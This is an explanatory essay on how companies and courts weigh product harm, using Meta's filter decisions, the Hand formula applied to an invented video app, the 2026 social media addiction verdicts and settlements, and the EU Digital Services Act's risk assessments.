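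The American states suing Meta allege that Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, received memos on this advice in 2020, cancelled a meeting to discuss it, and vetoed the proposed ban (complaint quoted in Fortune, 2023). Jurors in Tennessee saw emails in which several executives opposed the filters and planned to confront him (Hughes, 2026). One employee came close to asking him the own-children question. *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle) reports that she had two teenage daughters and wrote about the pressure on girls. She told him that she respected and supported his decision but, for the record, "I don't think it's the right call".

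Zuckerberg testified in February 2026 that Meta had allowed the filters, without recommending them, to protect free expression, and that denying people the tools would have been paternalistic. That is a real consideration, and the emails were chosen by lawyers looking for the most damaging ones. In March 2026 the jury in that trial found Meta and YouTube negligent, though Scientific American's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent in landmark social media addiction case* describes a verdict on the apps' design in general, not on the filters alone.

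Meta had done much of what a risk sweep requires. Staff had identified the harm, consulted outsiders and written it all down, but the person who made the decision gave more weight to something else and ruled against them. Better procedures for finding harm would not have changed the decision, though a rule giving the well-being team a veto might have.

Targets affect the result too. Duffy and colleagues report that a 2022 Instagram document projected that average use would rise from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg said that such milestones were forecasts, not goals, and that the company now focused on usefulness. But suppose the video app's team has a similar forecast to meet. Pausing the feed after twenty minutes would help the sleepless users but make the team miss its forecast, so even a team that cared about those users could keep postponing the change. Staff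 who look for harm also cost money. Silicon Republic reports that in 2021 Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, recommended to Zuckerberg a request for more people to work on users' well-being. Months later a finance executive answered that staffing was too constrained.

Unlike employees, founders with a controlling stake don't risk their jobs by objecting to a product. But a founder who needs another round of funding soon has a strong reason to conclude that the product is fine. If investors judge a young company mostly by its growth and how often users return, an endless feed will make the company look better to them.

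Founders can reduce this pressure by committing themselves before they know the answer, as Altman did in part. The founder of the video app could agree with her investors, when they invest, that an outside researcher will survey users and non-users after six months, and that the feed will pause by default if more than 3 percent of users report serious loss of sleep, regardless of the effect on viewing time. The feed would pause on the numbers above, since nearly 5 percent are losing sleep. The investors may refuse to sign, but she will at least learn what they expect of her before she spends their money.

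## How the law makes companies weigh harm

American and European law already require companies to weigh harm in some ways, though neither requires a company to show that its product does more good than harm overall. Even a founder who has promised her investors nothing may have to explain to a court why her app kept playing clips to a child at three in the morning. American courts mostly consider whether the company should have taken a particular precaution, while European regulators consider whether it has studied and reduced certain risks.

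### The Hand formula

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone. The best-known account of what is reasonable comes from an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944, when a barge broke loose, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the size of the loss if it did (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner is negligent to omit a precaution if

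*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours, so the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss.

To apply the formula to the invented video app, suppose that 200,000 of its users are under 18 and that clips play automatically all night. Suppose also that each year one in 1,000 of these children is seriously harmed by lost sleep, with an average loss of $20,000. The expected annual loss is $20 per child, or $4 million in total. The burden of a precaution includes lost advertising revenue, engineers' time and whatever enjoyment users give up.

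| Precaution for under-18s | Burden | Harm it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the feed after an hour at night | $0.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Switch off autoplay from midnight to 6 a.m. | $1.5 million | $2.4 million |
| Refuse them accounts | $30 million | $4 million |

The founder is negligent if she leaves autoplay on, because switching it off costs $1.5 million and prevents $2.4 million of harm. It is also worth choosing over the cheaper pause, though only just, since it costs $1.1 million more and prevents another $1.2 million of harm. She doesn't have to turn children away. (Australia's parliament, which made platforms do so, evidently saw the figures differently.)

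Only the harm that a precaution would prevent counts, so the founder needs to know what children would do without autoplay. If most of them tapped for the next clip anyway, so that switching autoplay off prevented $1.2 million of harm instead of $2.4 million, she would not have to switch it off. The same would be true if the risk were one in 2,000. Applying the formula therefore requires evidence about risk and children's behavior, which is the hardest kind to get.

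The negligence test also differs from a verdict on net harm. The app did 2 million units more good than harm in its first year, but the founder was still negligent about autoplay. A product that does harm on balance can pass if the burden of every available precaution is greater than the harm it would prevent. In principle, closing the app is a precaution too, and its burden is the loss of all the good the app does, so applying the formula to closure would produce something like a net verdict. Courts rarely go that far. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that courts judge how carefully people do something and generally not how much of it they do, so a careful driver isn't negligent for making a pointless journey.

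Negligence law also leaves out many of the people who would count in a product's net effect. A pupil whose classmates talk only about the app has lost something, but she would struggle to convince a court that the company owed her compensation.

### Comparing a design with a safer one

American law on defective products uses a similar comparison, the *risk-utility test*, in which the baseline is the same product built differently. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

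A carmaker therefore can't defend a fuel tank that bursts by listing the benefits of driving, as Mosseri defended social media by comparing it with cars. Its liability depends on whether a safer tank was feasible, what it would have cost, and whether it would have made the car worse in other ways. For the photo app, the test would focus on the public count of approvals, which did 3 million units of net harm even though the app did good overall. But a product with no safer version will usually pass, however harmful it is. The Restatement allows for exceptions, such as exploding cigars, which are so dangerous and of so little use that no sensible person would sell them.

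California goes further in one respect. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which is hard to do if it has never studied those risks.

Whether an app legally counts as a product is disputed. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the Los Angeles cases, dismissed the product-liability claims against social media companies but let the negligence claims continue. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, assessed the platforms' features one by one. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and appearance-altering filters. She rejected claims that platforms should have blocked late-night use or given the feed an end, because of Section 230, a 1996 federal law under which courts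 can't treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. So a court may be unable to require a precaution that is justified under the Hand formula.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Jury selection for the first of the thousands of suits to reach trial began in Los Angeles in January 2026. The plaintiff, K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, had sued four companies. Engadget's *Jury rules against Meta and YouTube in social media addiction case* reports that TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. She testified that she was hooked on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that by 13 she had suffered depression, self-harm and body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Her lawyers blamed design features such as endless feeds and autoplay.

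K.G.M.'s lawyers used Meta's internal documents to argue that the company had known of the danger. Besides the emails about cosmetic surgery filters, they questioned Mosseri about Project Myst, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta had run with the University of Chicago. It found that parental supervision had little connection with how well teenagers kept track of their use, which weakens the argument that parents can deal with the problem. It also found that teenagers who had been through difficult events did worse. K.G.M.'s lawyers could take this to mean that Meta knew vulnerable children were at greater risk, while Meta could take it to mean that the children's troubles came first. Mosseri testified that some use was problematic but that he would not call it a clinical addiction.

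After deliberating for nine days, jurors decided ten to two that the companies' designs had been a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm, according to Madhyamam's *Jury holds Meta, YouTube liable for addictive designs harming teen user*. They also found that both companies had failed to warn of the risks. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta and the rest from YouTube's owner, Google. The jury added $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

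Meta's share of the damages is $4.2 million, which the company earns in about eleven minutes. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes a juror who told reporters, "We wanted them to feel it." Thousands of similar awards would put more financial pressure on the company.

In theory, a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would take every precaution the Hand formula recommends, because doing so would save money. But few victims sue. If one in ten of the 200 children harmed each year by the video app won $20,000, the company would pay $400,000. Switching off autoplay would cost $1.5 million and reduce that bill by only $240,000. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts should correct for this by dividing damages by the chance that the injurer has to pay, which here would multiply them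 by ten. In Los Angeles the punitive damages only doubled the total, which would be about right if half of all victims were compensated.

A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). No second Los Angeles jury has ruled. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Two more, aged 16 and 18, came to court in October, but Meta settled with one just before the trial and with the other after jury selection had begun. Snap, the last defendant, settled with both on November 2 (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

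### Did the apps cause it?

Meta's main defence was that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site.

Epidemiology gives a rough way to assess Meta's defence. If a harm is *R* times as common among people exposed to something as among similar people who are not, and the exposure is the cause of the difference, the chance that it caused a particular exposed person's harm is

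(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

American courts sometimes use this formula in cases about toxic chemicals. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, which under the formula requires *R* to be above 2. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival raised the share of depressed students from 25 to 27 percent, so *R* is 1.08 and the chance that Facebook caused any one student's depression is about 7 percent. In the Australian survey, if roughly 25 in 100 of the heaviest-using girls have low well-being, compared with 10 in 100 moderate users, *R* is 2.5 and the chance that heavy use caused any one of those girls' low well-being is 60 percent. But the formula assumes that heavy use caused the difference, which the companies dispute.

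The verdict therefore goes further than the evidence as sceptics such as Odgers and Ferguson read it, since they doubt that the apps do the typical teenager much harm. But the jury had to decide only about K.G.M., who didn't have to be typical, and it heard her history in detail. A substantial factor also need not be the only cause or the largest one. The 7 percent figure covers only new cases of depression, but an app can also make an existing illness worse, and K.G.M. testified that her addiction had exacerbated her problems (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The verdict is a reasonable finding about one heavy user who started very young, but it is weak evidence of what the apps do to teenagers in general.

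### Free speech

The companies' other defence is that lawsuits over design are really lawsuits over speech. Reason's *A jury hit Meta with a $375 million verdict* (2026) complains that Section 230 and the free-speech protections of the First Amendment had long kept such cases out of court, and that states have got round both by saying that they are targeting product design. The *Volokh Amicus Brief* (2025), filed by outside parties in a case about platform features, argues that platforms are expressive products, and that the First Amendment bars negligence claims against their communicative features because those claims are about speech.

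Supporters of the lawsuits reply that a pause after an hour of clips has the same effect whatever the clips contain. That is true, but the harm depends on the content as well as the feed, because an endless feed of dull clips wouldn't keep people awake. A court can often separate the two in practice by considering whether the proposed remedy depends on what anyone posted. Switching off autoplay at night doesn't depend on it, whereas removing videos about dieting would.

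Even if free speech doesn't bar these cases, it affects the weighing. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, argues in a brief supporting neither a ban nor a redesign that liability could lead a platform to shut minors out of lawful speech, and that teaching parents and children to use the existing controls would be less burdensome. But teaching parents looks like a poor substitute if Project Myst was right that parental supervision makes little difference. Lost speech belongs in *B*, the burden in the Hand formula, along with the company's own lost advertising, though counting every interrupted video as censorship would overstate that burden.

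### Deception and the settlement with the states

Some of the largest sums have come from cases about lying. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about its failure to protect young users from child predators. In October 2026 a judge there ordered it to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy. Schuettler (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* that jurors had counted more than 43 million violations of consumer protection law, which comes to about $580 each. Meta called the lawsuit a tax on speech and expects to win on appeal.

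Under deception laws, the number of misleading statements or deceived users can matter more than the damage. In the case brought by the other states, Meta objected that the states counted teenagers whose use exceeded as little as half an hour a day in a given month, without showing that any of them had seen Meta's statements, believed them or suffered as a result, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. A deception law can punish a company that lied about a small harm and spare one that openly caused great harm. But it does discourage a company from telling the public something different from what it privately concluded about the harm.

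The states' case ended in the August settlement. The guaranteed part is about $12.7 billion over ten years, and related deals could bring the total to $18 billion. According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also stop showing them like counts, offer them a feed that isn't personalised, and ban the cosmetic surgery filters that Zuckerberg had refused to ban. An independent auditor will check its compliance.

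Meta agreed to pay another $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok adopt one-hour limits, night-time restrictions and age checks and pay a matching sum, according to Scientific American. Meta's own limit would then fall to one hour. Meta presumably cares a great deal about not being the only company restricted, since it will pay billions more if its rivals accept the same rules. The arrangement also deals with part of the collective trap, because a teenager misses less at night if her friends' apps are shut off too.

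Lawfare has published a free-speech objection to these terms, which is that states shouldn't obtain by settlement what the Constitution stops them from legislating. A federal appeals court blocked a California law that restricted like counts for teenagers because the state had less restrictive ways to protect their mental health. Meta agreed to the terms, but its teenage users had no say.

### Does liability discourage research?

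Lawsuits punish companies for ignoring harm, but they also make it legally risky for a company to have studied it. Negligence covers what a company should have known, so ignorance isn't a complete defence. But a lawyer can show a jury an internal memo far more easily than she can prove what a study would have found.

There is evidence that Meta's lawyers thought this way. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia Superior Court found that they had advised staff to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's legal risk. She ruled that Meta couldn't keep the relevant documents secret as legal advice. Meta denied deleting any findings. The following month, school districts suing Meta in federal court described Project Mercury in a filing. In this 2020 study, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness.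 The districts allege that Meta abandoned the work because it disliked the result. Meta says the method was flawed, since participants may have felt better because they expected to.

Juries can also punish a company for having weighed the harm. W. Kip Viscusi, in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), presented hundreds of jury-eligible people with accounts of a car company that had sold vehicles with a deadly defect. They tended to award higher punitive damages if the company had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save, which is the comparison the Hand formula calls for. Jurors may reasonably dislike a company that prices deaths and then decides to allow them, but such awards give its lawyers a reason to advise against putting the calculation in writing.

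Liability doesn't stop all research. Meta cooperated in the deactivation experiments by Allcott and colleagues, even though it was already facing lawsuits when the results appeared. A company may also want a good study to show that its product is safe or that a cheap precaution works. Liability most discourages studies of popular features that the company suspects are harmful, which are the studies that would help most.

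American law already deals with a similar problem after accidents. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent, partly because companies might otherwise leave the danger in place. Lawmakers could protect internal safety studies in the same way if the company published them or gave them to a regulator. Complete protection would go too far, since it would have kept the emails about the filters from the jury. Lawmakers could also require companies to do the research.

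### Compulsory assessments in Europe

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the *systemic risks* of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They have to consider the spread of illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. They must take account of how severe and how probable each risk is, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

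Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as changing a feature's design or the system that recommends posts. Outside auditors check compliance every year, the platforms publish reports, and the European Commission can fine platforms up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. A platform therefore breaks the law if it avoids studying a risk, even though not knowing about the risk might have protected it in an American court.

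These assessments cover effects on society that no injured person could sue over, such as damage to an election. They don't list benefits, so they can't measure a product's net effect. Benefits are considered only indirectly, because a measure must be proportionate and the platform must consider how the measure affects rights such as free expression. A company could comply with both articles even if its product did more harm than good, provided it had taken every reasonable measure to reduce the risks.

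The main weakness is that each company assesses itself and pays its own auditor. The Commission has challenged some of the results. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had based its assessment on general industry information instead of its own marketplace, and so had probably underestimated how many illegal products it was selling. In December 2025 it imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers seeking data. Although the fine did not directly concern risk assessment, outsiders can hardly check a company's assessment without data.

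The requirement to assess a feature before launch has had the quickest effect. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain without first submitting an assessment of the addiction risk. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and that August made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

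In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on its main app could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time children spent on the app at night. It suggested phasing out endless scrolling and introducing effective breaks, including at night. TikTok rejected the findings, and under the Act it can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.
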